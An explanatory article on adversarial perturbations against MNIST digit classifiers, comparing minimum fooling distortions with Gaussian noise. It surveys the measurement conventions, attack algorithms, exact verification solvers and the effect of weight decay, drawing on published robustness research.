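# The smallest pixel distortion that fools an image classifier, compared with random Gaussian noise

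## The two kinds of distortion and how their size is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. A small, carefully computed change to the picture can make it return the wrong label, while random noise many times larger often doesn't change the label.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured this contrast on handwritten digits. For each digit, they computed a change that would fool a given classifier. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 per pixel, about sixteen times as large, made the digits "hardly readable", but 51% of them still got the right label.

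The 0% accuracy is partly a result of the method, because Szegedy and colleagues searched for a change to each image until they found one that fooled the classifier. A successful search therefore always gives 0%. They discovered how small the changes could be, at 0.06 for a linear classifier, the simplest kind, and 0.063 for a neural network with two intermediate layers of 200 units each. The 51% is an ordinary measurement, but they did not say which of their models it came from.

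In their December 2013 paper, they named the altered images adversarial examples, a term still used today. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar method that year. It also notes that researchers had shown by 2004 that the linear classifiers in spam filters had adversarial examples.

### Images as points in a space

A computer stores a grey-scale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. If those numbers serve as coordinates, the image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel. Changing one pixel's brightness moves the point along one axis, and changing several moves it diagonally. Each move has a length and a direction, and the direction describes which pixels get lighter or darker and in what proportion.

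The digits in the 2013 experiments come from MNIST, a dataset that Burges, Cortes and LeCun built from NIST's collections of handwriting. It has 70,000 images in ten classes of roughly equal size, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Raw brightness values range from 0 to 255, but researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still does. Every possible image then lies inside a cube with sides of length 1. People can read essentially all the digits, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), so a classifier's errors are rarely due to illegible handwriting.

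Training adjusts the numbers inside a classifier so that its answers match the known labels of the training images as closely as possible. Training accuracy is the share of those images that the classifier labels correctly. Test accuracy is the same share for images not used in training, and it is the better guide to performance on new digits. The network with two layers of 200 units mislabeled none of its training images and 1.54% of the test images. Although it was accurate on both sets, the small computed changes fooled it even on the training images.

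A typical classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of points where their scores are equal. Together, these boundaries form the decision boundary, which divides the space of images into regions, each with its own label. The boundary between any two classes is flat in a linear classifier, where every score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, but it can curve in a neural network.

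### A computed change and a random one

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed using the classifier, that makes the classifier mislabel it. If each image is treated as a point in space, the perturbation moves that point across the classifier's decision boundary. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) point out in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that the usual definition assumes the change is small enough for the original label to remain correct. Otherwise a person could redraw a 3 as an 8 and count the classifier's "8" as an error. Each perturbation is also specific to an image and a classifier, since the direction to the nearest part of the boundary differs from image to image.

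Gaussian noise depends on neither. To add noise of size σ, one draws a random number for each pixel from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds it to that pixel's value. About two thirds of the draws fall between −σ and σ. The probability of a noise pattern depends only on its length, so every direction in the 784-dimensional space is equally likely.

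### RMS distortion and L2 length

Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change by the root of the mean squared pixel change, or RMS distortion. With xᵢ for the original value of pixel i, x′ᵢ for its new value and n for the number of pixels, the formula is

RMS distortion = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

Squaring stops increases and decreases from cancelling out, and dividing by n makes the result a figure per pixel. If every pixel moved up or down by 6% of the brightness range, or about 15 of the 255 raw steps, the RMS distortion would be 0.06. In the paper's figure captions, "stddev" means the same quantity, because it equals the standard deviation of the pixel changes when those changes average to zero.

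Most later work uses the L2 length, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points:

L2 length = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ) = √n × RMS distortion

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √n = √784 = 28. An RMS distortion of 0.06 has an L2 length of 0.06 × 28 = 1.68.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls the L2 distance "root-mean-square", although its formula does not divide by n. Comparing one of its MNIST figures with one from 2013 without converting therefore gives an error of a factor of 28. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) uses the 2013 measure and explicitly defines it as the L2 length divided by √n.

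Other L2 distances show how large 1.68 is. Carlini and Wagner point out that switching one pixel from full-on to full-off is a change of 1. The smallest distance between MNIST digits of different classes is 3.03, according to Risse and colleagues. The largest possible distance between two legitimate images is 28, the diagonal of the whole cube. This is the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one, which differ by 1 in each of the 784 pixels.

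| Change to an MNIST image | RMS distortion | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 0.036 | 1 |
| Adversarial perturbation, linear classifier | 0.06 | 1.68 |
| Adversarial perturbation, network with two layers of 200 | 0.063 | 1.76 |
| Smallest distance between digits of different classes | 0.108 | 3.03 |
| Gaussian noise of size 1 (typical sample) | 1 | 28 |
| Every pixel from black to white | 1 | 28 |

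Neither measure shows how a change is spread over the picture. A length of 1.68 could be a faint shift of 0.06 in every pixel, or fewer than three pixels flipped from black to white, since 1.68² is about 2.8. Two other common measures distinguish these cases. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel, and the L0 distance is the number of pixels that change. Carlini and Wagner don't consider length, L∞ or L0 a perfect match for what people see.

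### Why a noise sample has an almost fixed length

The table lists a typical length for the noise, and the lengths of random samples hardly vary from it. A single draw from a normal distribution is often near zero and sometimes two or three times σ, but across 784 pixels the large and small draws even out.

The squared length of a noise sample is the sum of the squared changes to its n pixels. Each squared change has a mean of σ² and a variance of 2σ⁴. Because the changes are independent, the squared length has a mean of nσ² and a variance of 2nσ⁴, and the typical length is σ√n. For σ = 1 and n = 784, the squared length has a mean of 784 and a standard deviation of √1568, or about 40, which is 5% of the mean. Taking the square root halves the relative spread, so the length averages about 28 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and about 95% of samples have lengths between 26.6 and 29.4.

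Wegner (2021) proves in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* that, for σ = 1, the average length of a Gaussian noise vector in n dimensions differs from √n by at most 1/√n, and the variance of the length never exceeds 2 for any n. In his simulation of 100 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the average length was 31.61, compared with √1000 ≈ 31.62, and the variance was 0.45.

Noise almost never has a small length, even though "no change" is the single most probable pattern. *Experiments with Random Projection* (Dasgupta, 2013) explains this by considering how much space there is at each distance from the centre. The probability density falls with distance, but the surface of a sphere of radius r in n dimensions grows as r to the power n − 1. In 784 dimensions, the growth in surface outweighs the fall in density until r is very close to 28, after which the fall in density is the larger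 effect. Nearly all the probability therefore lies in a thin shell around that radius. The paper also gives a bound, which is loose for 784 dimensions, under which fewer than 6 samples in 10,000 would have a length outside the range from 19.8 to 34.3.

*Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling* (2025) proves that the spread of the length also stays constant as the dimension grows for any log-concave distribution scaled to have the same variance in every direction. This wider family includes the normal distribution and noise drawn evenly from a fixed interval for each pixel.

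In the 2013 comparison, σ and RMS distortion are therefore on the same scale. Unless the noisy pixels are clipped back into the range from 0 to 1, a noise sample of size σ nearly always has an RMS distortion within about 5% of σ. Szegedy and colleagues accordingly list noise of size 0.1 with a distortion of 0.1. Adding Gaussian noise to a digit moves it a known distance in a random direction. A noise sample with σ = 0.06 is about as long as an adversarial perturbation of length 1.68 and differs from it only in direction.

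### Equal size and equal damage

The main comparison, 0.06 against 1, combines two separate questions. One is how much each kind of distortion raises the error rate when both are the same size. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on three small networks that mislabelled about 2% of unaltered test digits. Gaussian noise of size 0.06 raised the error rates only to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Adversarial perturbations of about that size, computed for each network, raised them to 100%.

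The factor of sixteen compares the size of a perturbation that fools the classifier on every image with the size of noise that fools it on about half of them, so it doesn't show how much larger noise must be to do equal damage. Noise of any size cannot reduce accuracy to 0%. Once it completely obscures the digit, the classifier's answer no longer depends on which digit was there, and with ten classes of similar size, about one answer in ten is right by chance. Comparing the two at equal damage therefore requires choosing an error rate, and the factor changes with that choice.

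Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measure adversarial distortion as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. For random distortion, they fix a tolerated error rate and find the radius of the largest sphere around the image on which random points change the label no more often than that rate. They then average each quantity over all images. The sphere approximates Gaussian noise reasonably well, because noise with standard deviation σ in each of n pixel values lies almost exactly on a sphere of radius σ√n. The 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues uses no error rate and instead measures how far one must move along a single random direction, forwards or backwards, before the label changes. Under either definition, each image has one distance to the nearest point of the boundary and another to the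 boundary in a random direction.

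## How the smallest fooling distortion is found

Szegedy and colleagues set up the search for a fooling change as a minimisation problem. Given an image x, a classifier f and a chosen wrong label l, they wanted the shortest change r that gives the image that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to

1. f(x + r) = l
2. x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 length of the change and m is the number of pixels. The second condition keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is still a valid image. Several changes may tie for the shortest, and any of them gives the minimum distortion for that label.

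The first condition makes the problem hard. Labels are discrete, so a slight change to one pixel almost always leaves the label unchanged. A search therefore can't use the label alone to determine how to change the pixels.

### Replacing the condition with a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the first condition with a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the classifier comes to favour l. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to l, which is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 0 for a probability of 1. They then minimised

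c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The first term keeps the image close to the original, the second moves the classifier's prediction towards the label l, and the positive constant c sets the balance between them.

This sum is minimised with box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden-Fletcher-Goldfarb-Shanno), a standard algorithm. It starts from the gradient, which lists how fast the sum changes with each pixel. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the neural network. The simplest method would take a small step downhill and repeat. L-BFGS also estimates the curvature, meaning how the slope changes from place to place, and takes longer steps where the slope changes slowly. A full table of curvatures for 784 pixels would have 784² = 614,656 entries, so L-BFGS stores only the last few steps and how the gradient changed along each. When a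 pixel reaches 0 or 1, the box-constrained version holds it at that limit and goes on adjusting the others.

The whole procedure for one image runs as follows:

1. Choose a wrong label l and a value of c.
2. Run L-BFGS to find the r that minimises the sum.
3. Check whether the classifier now returns l.
4. Adjust c and repeat, keeping the shortest r that succeeds.

The paper describes the last step as finding "the minimum c>0" at which the result gets the label l. Read literally, this picks the wrong end of the range, because the smallest distortion comes from the largest c that still produces l. When c is close to 0, there is almost no penalty on the size of r, so r grows until the classifier is as confident in l as it can be. When c is very large, the penalty keeps r at zero and the label doesn't change.

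A short argument shows that raising c never lengthens the solution. Suppose r₁ is the best change for c₁, and r₂ is the best change for a larger constant c₂. Each must do at least as well as the other under its own constant:

c₁|r₁| + loss₁ ≤ c₁|r₂| + loss₂

c₂|r₂| + loss₂ ≤ c₂|r₁| + loss₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves (c₂ − c₁)(|r₂| − |r₁|) ≤ 0. Since c₂ is larger than c₁, r₂ can't be longer than r₁. The phrase "minimum c" would be right if the constant multiplied the loss instead, as it does in Carlini and Wagner's later version.

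Szegedy and colleagues add that the penalty method would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped. The loss of a linear classifier is convex, but even then the method is strictly exact only for two classes, because with ten the loss also depends slightly on the scores of the other eight. The loss of a neural network can have many valleys, and L-BFGS descends into one it can reach from its starting point, so it may miss a smaller distortion in another.

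### The exact answer for a flat boundary

For a flat decision boundary, no search is necessary. Take a classifier with two labels that returns one where w·x + b is positive and the other where it is negative. Here w holds one weight per pixel, w·x is the weighted sum of the pixel values, and b is a constant. A change r brings the image to the boundary when

w·r = −(w·x + b)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a change of a given length can achieve: |w·r| is at most ‖w‖‖r‖, and it reaches that limit only when r is parallel to w. Any change that reaches the boundary therefore has a length of at least

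|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

and the change r = −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖² has exactly this length. Going any further in the same direction changes the label.

For example, a two-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.5) and a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −2.5 give a score of w·x + b = 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1. Since ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away. The shortest change that reaches it is r = −(3, 4)/25 = (−0.12, −0.16). This moves the image to (0.38, 0.34), where the score is 3 × 0.38 + 4 × 0.34 − 2.5 = 0. The RMS distortion over the two pixels is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141.

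Both pixels change, and the one with the larger weight changes more. Darkening only the second pixel would take a change of 0.25, and darkening only the first would take 0.33. The smallest change depends on how size is measured. By L1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, it is the change of 0.25 to the second pixel alone. By L∞ distance, it is a darkening of both pixels by 1/7, or about 0.143.

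Limits on brightness can make the smallest fooling distortion larger. From x = (1, 0.05), the same boundary is 0.14 away, but the shortest route would make the second pixel negative. Clipping that pixel back to 0 gives (0.916, 0), where the score is still positive and the label hasn't changed. The shortest change within the limits lowers the first pixel to 0.833 and the second to 0, a distance of 0.174. This matters for MNIST, where most pixels are black background and can't get any darker.

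Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much the order of these steps can matter on larger images. They limited both the total L1 change and the change to each pixel value. When they enforced the limit on each pixel value during the search, the attacks kept up to 88 percentage points more of their success than when they clipped the finished perturbations.

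### A chosen label and the nearest label

Each digit has nine wrong labels. In a linear classifier, the distance from an image to the flat boundary between the correct label and a wrong one is the difference between their scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The label with the second-highest score isn't always the nearest wrong one, because a lower-scoring label's weights may differ more from the correct label's, so a smaller distortion can be enough to close the gap in scores.

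A targeted search looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier output one chosen label, while an untargeted search accepts any wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues defined the problem as a targeted search, and they chose "ostrich" as the target label for every image displayed in their paper.

The minimum distortion of an image is untargeted, meaning that it is the distance to the nearest wrong label, whichever label that is. A targeted search can only match or exceed it. Suppose that in the two-pixel example a third label began where the first pixel reached 0.9. A search for that label would correctly give a distance of 0.4, although a change of 0.2 is enough to produce a different wrong label. With ten labels, one can find the minimum by running nine targeted searches and keeping the shortest distance. Szegedy and colleagues don't say how they chose l for the digits, so some of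 their distances may be larger than the minimum for this reason alone.

Later attacks often use a target label only to guide the search. An untargeted attack may need the gradient of every class score at each step, which takes a lot of computation for a dataset with 1,000 labels. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, therefore add a second mode that searches toward one likely wrong label but counts any misclassification as a success. They report that this mode almost always does better than the ordinary one on large colour-image datasets, and almost always worse on MNIST.

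### Why a search gives only an upper bound

If a search finds a fooling change of length 1.7, the image's minimum distortion is at most 1.7. A shorter change may still exist in a direction the search didn't cover. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, compare this to looking for bugs in software, where failing to find one doesn't prove that there are none.

Trying every direction is impossible in 784 dimensions, and there is probably no efficient alternative. Most of the later work concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. According to *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020), finding the minimum distortion for these networks is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

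The average distortions from 2013 are therefore upper bounds on the true averages. A better search could lower them but never raise them.

### Later minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack is an algorithm that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label. Several successors to the 2013 method use the flat-boundary formula or control the perturbation's size more directly.

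DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, applies the formula repeatedly. At the current point, it replaces each class score with a linear approximation, which makes all the boundaries flat. It then computes the distance to each boundary and steps to the nearest. Because the real scores curve, the step may fall short, so DeepFool repeats the calculation from each new point until the label changes. Croce and Hein point out that DeepFool is very fast but typically moves further from the original image than it needs to, because its later steps are not pulled back towards that image.

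The attack by Carlini and Wagner keeps the penalty approach but uses a different loss. For a target t, it minimises

d(x, x′) + c · max( max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zₜ, 0 )

where d is the distance from the original image x to the altered image x′, and Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i at x′. The loss is the amount by which the target's score trails the best of the others. Once the target leads, the loss is 0, and the attack gains nothing from making the classifier more confident. From then on it can only improve by shortening the change. The logarithmic loss keeps rewarding confidence however large the target's lead.

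FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack of Croce and Hein, uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool but adds several ways of staying close to the original image. At each step, it finds the nearest point on the approximate boundary that has valid pixel values, once starting from the current point and once from the original. It then moves to a weighted average of the two results, overshooting slightly to cross the boundary. The weight on the result from the original depends on how far the current point and the original are from the boundary, with a maximum of 10% for MNIST. When the label changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so that it follows the boundary closer to the original. It finishes with a short search along the straight line between the original and the best point so far. FAB can also restart from random points near the image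 to look for other local minima.

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, or FMN, repeatedly adjusts a limit on the size of the change. In each round, as Mura and colleagues describe it, FMN lowers the limit by a small percentage if the current image fools the classifier and raises it otherwise. It then takes a gradient step towards misclassification and adjusts the result to fit within the limit and the brightness range. The percentage starts at 5% and shrinks towards zero, so the limit moves back and forth across the boundary by smaller and smaller amounts. At the end, FMN returns the smallest successful change it found. Mura and colleagues made the attack's loss, optimiser and step-size rule interchangeable, tuned them for each of 12 classifiers trained to resist attacks, and found smaller perturbations than before.

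Croce and Hein ran three of these attacks on the same three MNIST networks, each with two convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) and two ordinary layers. One network had normal training, and the other two had adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images that an attack generates against it during training. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations that each attack found, excluding images the network already mislabelled.

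| MNIST network | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |

On the normal network, DeepFool's changes are 13% longer than FAB's, and the other two attacks give nearly equal lengths. The results differ much more in the last row, where L∞ training increased the L2 length needed to fool the network more than fourfold as measured by DeepFool, but only 12% as measured by FAB. On 500 test images with changes of up to length 2, the network still classified 91.6% correctly under DeepFool, 64.4% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 0.2% under FAB with 100 restarts. Croce and Hein attribute such failures to gradient masking, where fooling changes exist but the gradient is a poor guide to them.

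How far a search overshoots therefore depends on the network as well as the algorithm. The 2013 networks had no adversarial training of this kind, so the first row is the closest match to them. The two attacks nearly agree in that row, which is encouraging, but because they follow similar gradients, both could miss the same smaller change.

### The robustness–perturbation curve

The minimum distortions of individual images provide more information than their average. For any size ε, the share of images whose minimum distortion is larger than ε is the classifier's accuracy when an attacker may change every image by up to ε. Plotting this share against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve. A fixed-budget evaluation, which tests only one ε, gives a single point on this curve.

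For the normally trained MNIST network, FAB with 100 restarts gives the following curve. Accuracy without any change is 98.7%.

| Largest allowed L2 length | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images still correct | 92.6% | 46.2% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

For most images, the smallest distortion that fools the network has a length between 0.5 and 1.5, and for about half it is below 1. The area under the whole curve equals the average minimum distortion, if images that the network already mislabels count as 0. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.98, close to the average of 1.00 that Croce and Hein report for the correctly classified images.

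Each distance found by a search is an upper bound on the smallest distance that fools the classifier, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. More searching can lower the measured curve but can't raise it.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues used this property to combine attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026). They took 30 classifiers trained to resist perturbations, 20 for the small colour images of CIFAR-10 and 10 for the photographs of ImageNet, and attacked 1,000 images for each. They used seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN. They also ran the attacks from random starting points and with each of the nine most likely wrong labels as a guide. For each image, they kept the smallest distance any run found. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier.

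Running the entire pool on a new classifier would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues looked for combinations that needed less. They measured computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the classifier as one. They used 17 of the classifiers to build an ensemble step by step, each time adding the run that brought the curve closest to the frontier per extra query. They saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image and tested all three versions on the remaining 13 classifiers.

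An ensemble's score is based on the curve of an imaginary classifier that loses no accuracy until the distance at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. The score is the area that the ensemble cuts away from under this curve, as a percentage of the area that the frontier cuts away. For L2 length, the average score on the 13 new classifiers rose from 98.83% with 4,000 queries to 99.56% with 12,000. The largest L2 ensemble combined three attacks and used about half its queries on one of them, Primal-Dual Gradient Descent.

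Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack, the standard package of four attacks for fixed-budget evaluation. They ran AutoAttack at ten distortion sizes per classifier to trace a curve. By L2 distance, the smallest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 classifiers. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles matched or beat it on all 13 by L1 distance and on 10 by L∞ distance. At the single L2 size that AutoAttack normally uses, the largest ensemble left accuracy 1.5 percentage points lower on average than AutoAttack did. The biggest difference was on an ImageNet classifier, whose accuracy fell to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. At the usual L∞ size, AutoAttack did better by 0.2 points.

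The study shows that a widely used evaluation can still miss shorter perturbations, especially when length is measured in L2. Its frontier is only the best result from a particular pool of attacks, so a score of 99.56% means that an ensemble came close to the shortest distances found for those classifiers. Those distances may be longer than the true minimums.

### Exact minimum distortions on small networks

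Exact solvers can compute the true minimum for small ReLU networks, which shows how much larger the distortion found by a search is. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning 0. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and the shortest change is easy to find. The difficulty is that k undecided units can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states. Exact solvers reduce the work by proving that most of these combinations can't contain the answer.

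Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a solver called Reluplex. Given an image and a distance δ, Reluplex either returns a change within δ that fools the classifier or proves that none exists. They started with 0 as the lower bound on the smallest fooling distortion and the size of the perturbation from Carlini and Wagner's attack as the upper bound. They then tested distances between the bounds, moving one bound each time, until the bounds were less than 0.001 apart.

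Their network had three layers of 24 units and an accuracy of 97%. They took ten MNIST digits and looked for the smallest change towards each of the nine wrong labels, giving 90 problems. Using L∞ distance, Reluplex finished 38 of them. On these, the attack's distances averaged 0.042 and the true minimum distances averaged 0.038, with an average improvement per problem of 11.6%. On an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex finished 81 problems, and the average improvement was again 11.6%. Using L1 distance, it finished 64 problems on the adversarially trained network, with an average improvement of 6.3%, but only 6 on the original network.

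In many cases the error was much larger than average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. For one image of a 9, it was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target label. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to the first steps of the search, where the gradient led away from the best solution and towards a worse local minimum. Random first steps didn't help much, but the search reached the known minimum if it began with a small step towards it.

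Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found a much faster exact method. They rewrote the network as a set of linear inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. For a ReLU unit with input z between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ z − L(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

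If a = 1, these inequalities force y to equal z, and if a = 0, they force y to be 0. A general-purpose optimiser can then minimise the distance subject to all the inequalities. The problem stays linear with L1 or L∞ distance, while L2 distance makes the objective quadratic.

Tight limits eliminate most of the computation. If L is above 0 or U is below 0, the unit can't switch and needs no 0-or-1 variable. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLU units, an average of only 121 per image could switch under changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The method found minimum L∞ distortions 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex.

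Most of the experiments by Tjeng and colleagues used a fixed distortion budget, so they measure how often a search misses a fooling change, but not how far the changes it finds exceed the minimum. On a network trained to withstand L∞ changes of 0.4, projected gradient descent, a standard gradient attack, produced errors on 39.22% of test images, while the exact share that could be fooled was 48.98%. On a network trained and tested at 0.1, the two figures were 4.11% and 4.38%. The attack was most likely to fail on images whose minimum distortion was only slightly below the budget.

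Tjeng and colleagues also tested methods that approach the minimum from below, by quickly proving that no change shorter than some distance can fool the network. On small MNIST networks with two or three layers of 20 units, the best lower bound on L∞ distance was less than half the true minimum. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, a search from above came much closer to the minimum.

Attacks released after 2017 also find distortions larger than necessary. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) took the smallest L∞ distances that AutoAttack found for 40 digits on each of three MNIST networks and tried to reduce them with an exact procedure. The procedure lowered each distance by 2% at a time until it proved that no smaller distortion would fool the network or 30 minutes had passed. It reduced 53.3% of the 120 distances, by 26.3% on average and by 58% at most.

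Exact methods remain slow. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports that computing minimum L1 distortions was manageable only for the smaller MNIST networks it tested. *FormuEvo* (2026) still includes this type of problem in a set of tests for mixed-integer solvers, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) demonstrates a solver for convolutional networks on a single image of a handwritten 6.

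Even an exact answer applies to a mathematical description of the network, and may not hold when a computer runs the network with rounded numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrates this with MNIST networks deliberately altered to be sensitive to rounding. One of them classified 98.11% of test digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. State-of-the-art verifiers didn't cover every environment in which such a network might run. Ordinary networks don't contain this alteration, so rounding should matter far less for them.

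No exact result exists for the neural networks of 2013, because their units followed a smooth S-shaped curve that these solvers can't represent exactly. An imperfect search can only make the gap between noise and the adversarial perturbation look smaller than it is. The measured overshoots are for L∞ and L1 distances rather than L2 length, so they give only a rough guide to how much smaller. An overshoot of 11.6% would lower the 2013 figure of 0.063 to about 0.056, and one of 40% would lower it to about 0.038. Noise of size 1 would then be 18 or 26 times as large as the adversarial perturbation, instead of 16 times.

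## What the 2013 MNIST experiments found

Szegedy and colleagues ran their search on six classifiers of MNIST digits. Three were linear softmax classifiers, which have no intermediate layers and use the softmax formula to turn the ten class scores into probabilities. Two were neural networks with two intermediate layers. Each of these layers had 100 units in one network and 200 in the other, and each unit passed a weighted sum of its inputs through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

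The sixth classifier started from an autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to reproduce its input from the outputs of an intermediate layer. That layer had 400 sigmoid units and was sparse, so only a few units responded strongly to any one image. Szegedy and colleagues then held the layer fixed and trained a softmax classifier on its outputs.

All six used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that training minimises along with the classification loss. For each layer, the penalty is

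λ Σ wᵢ² / k

where the wᵢ are the layer's weights, k is its number of units, and λ sets the strength. The three linear classifiers differed only in λ. The largest value, 1, was deliberately extreme, to test whether the search would still find adversarial perturbations.

| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
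| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The last column is the RMS distortion that the search needed to make the classifier wrong on every training digit, averaged over the digits. (The figure of 0.063 for the 200-unit network comes from the caption to a set of sample digits.)

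Accuracy on ordinary digits poorly predicts how much distortion is needed to fool a classifier. The linear classifier with λ = 1 mislabels a fifth of the digits, but fooling it takes more than twice the distortion that fools either sigmoid network. The autoencoder-based classifier is about as accurate on test digits as the sigmoid networks, but fooling it takes 32% to 48% more distortion on average.

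The perturbations for the most heavily penalised classifier have an RMS distortion of 0.14, which is an L2 length of 3.92. This is more than the 3.03 that separates the two closest MNIST digits of different classes, so these perturbations are not tiny by the standards of the dataset. The perturbations for the sigmoid networks have L2 lengths of 1.62 and 1.82, well below that distance.

### Why heavy weight decay raised the distortion

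Smaller weights do not by themselves make a linear classifier harder to fool, as Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) point out in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. With two classes, the boundary is where w·x + b = 0. Halving both w and b halves every score but does not move the boundary, so every image stays the same distance from it.

Weight decay matters because it changes which boundary training prefers. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, work through the two-class case. Let d(x) be the distance from image x to the boundary, with a sign showing the side, and let y be +1 or −1 according to the image's true class. The product y·d(x) is positive for a correctly labelled image. A common training loss for one image is

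ln(1 + e^(−‖w‖ · y · d(x)))

so the length of w acts as a multiplier on the distance.

When ‖w‖ is large, the loss is close to zero for nearly every correctly labelled image, whether it is far from the boundary or close to it. Only the mislabelled images still contribute much, and training turns the boundary to fit them. When ‖w‖ is small, the loss is approximately

ln 2 − ½ ‖w‖ · y · d(x)

for every image. Training can then lower the total only by increasing the average distance of all the images from the boundary, even if a few end up on the wrong side.

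With two classes of equal size, that average distance is

½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

where i and j are the mean images of the two classes and θ is the angle between w and the line joining them. The distance between the means is fixed by the data, so only the angle can change. The average is largest at θ = 0, where the boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two means. It shrinks towards zero as the boundary tilts.

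Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers on every pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 images per class and 81 strengths of weight decay. Under weak decay, the boundary tilted towards directions in which the digits vary little. This let it fit a few more training images but brought it closer to all the others. Under strong decay, the boundary became perpendicular to the line between the two class means. Training error was lowest with weak decay, the average distance from the images to the boundary was greatest with strong decay, and test error was lowest at an intermediate strength.

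The formula also helps to explain an error rate as high as 21.2%. The constant b cancels out of the average distance, so under very strong decay the training loss hardly controls where the boundary sits between the two means. The boundary can therefore be poorly positioned even if its direction is the best possible. The 2013 classifiers had ten classes, so the two-class argument applies to them only pair by pair, but the table shows the predicted increase in both distance and error.

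Galloway and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained a classifier to separate 3s from 7s. They set its starting weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and trained it with weight decay. It misclassified 59% of digits under an attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.25, and 4% of unaltered test digits. The ordinarily trained classifier in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had misclassified 99% and 1.6% respectively.

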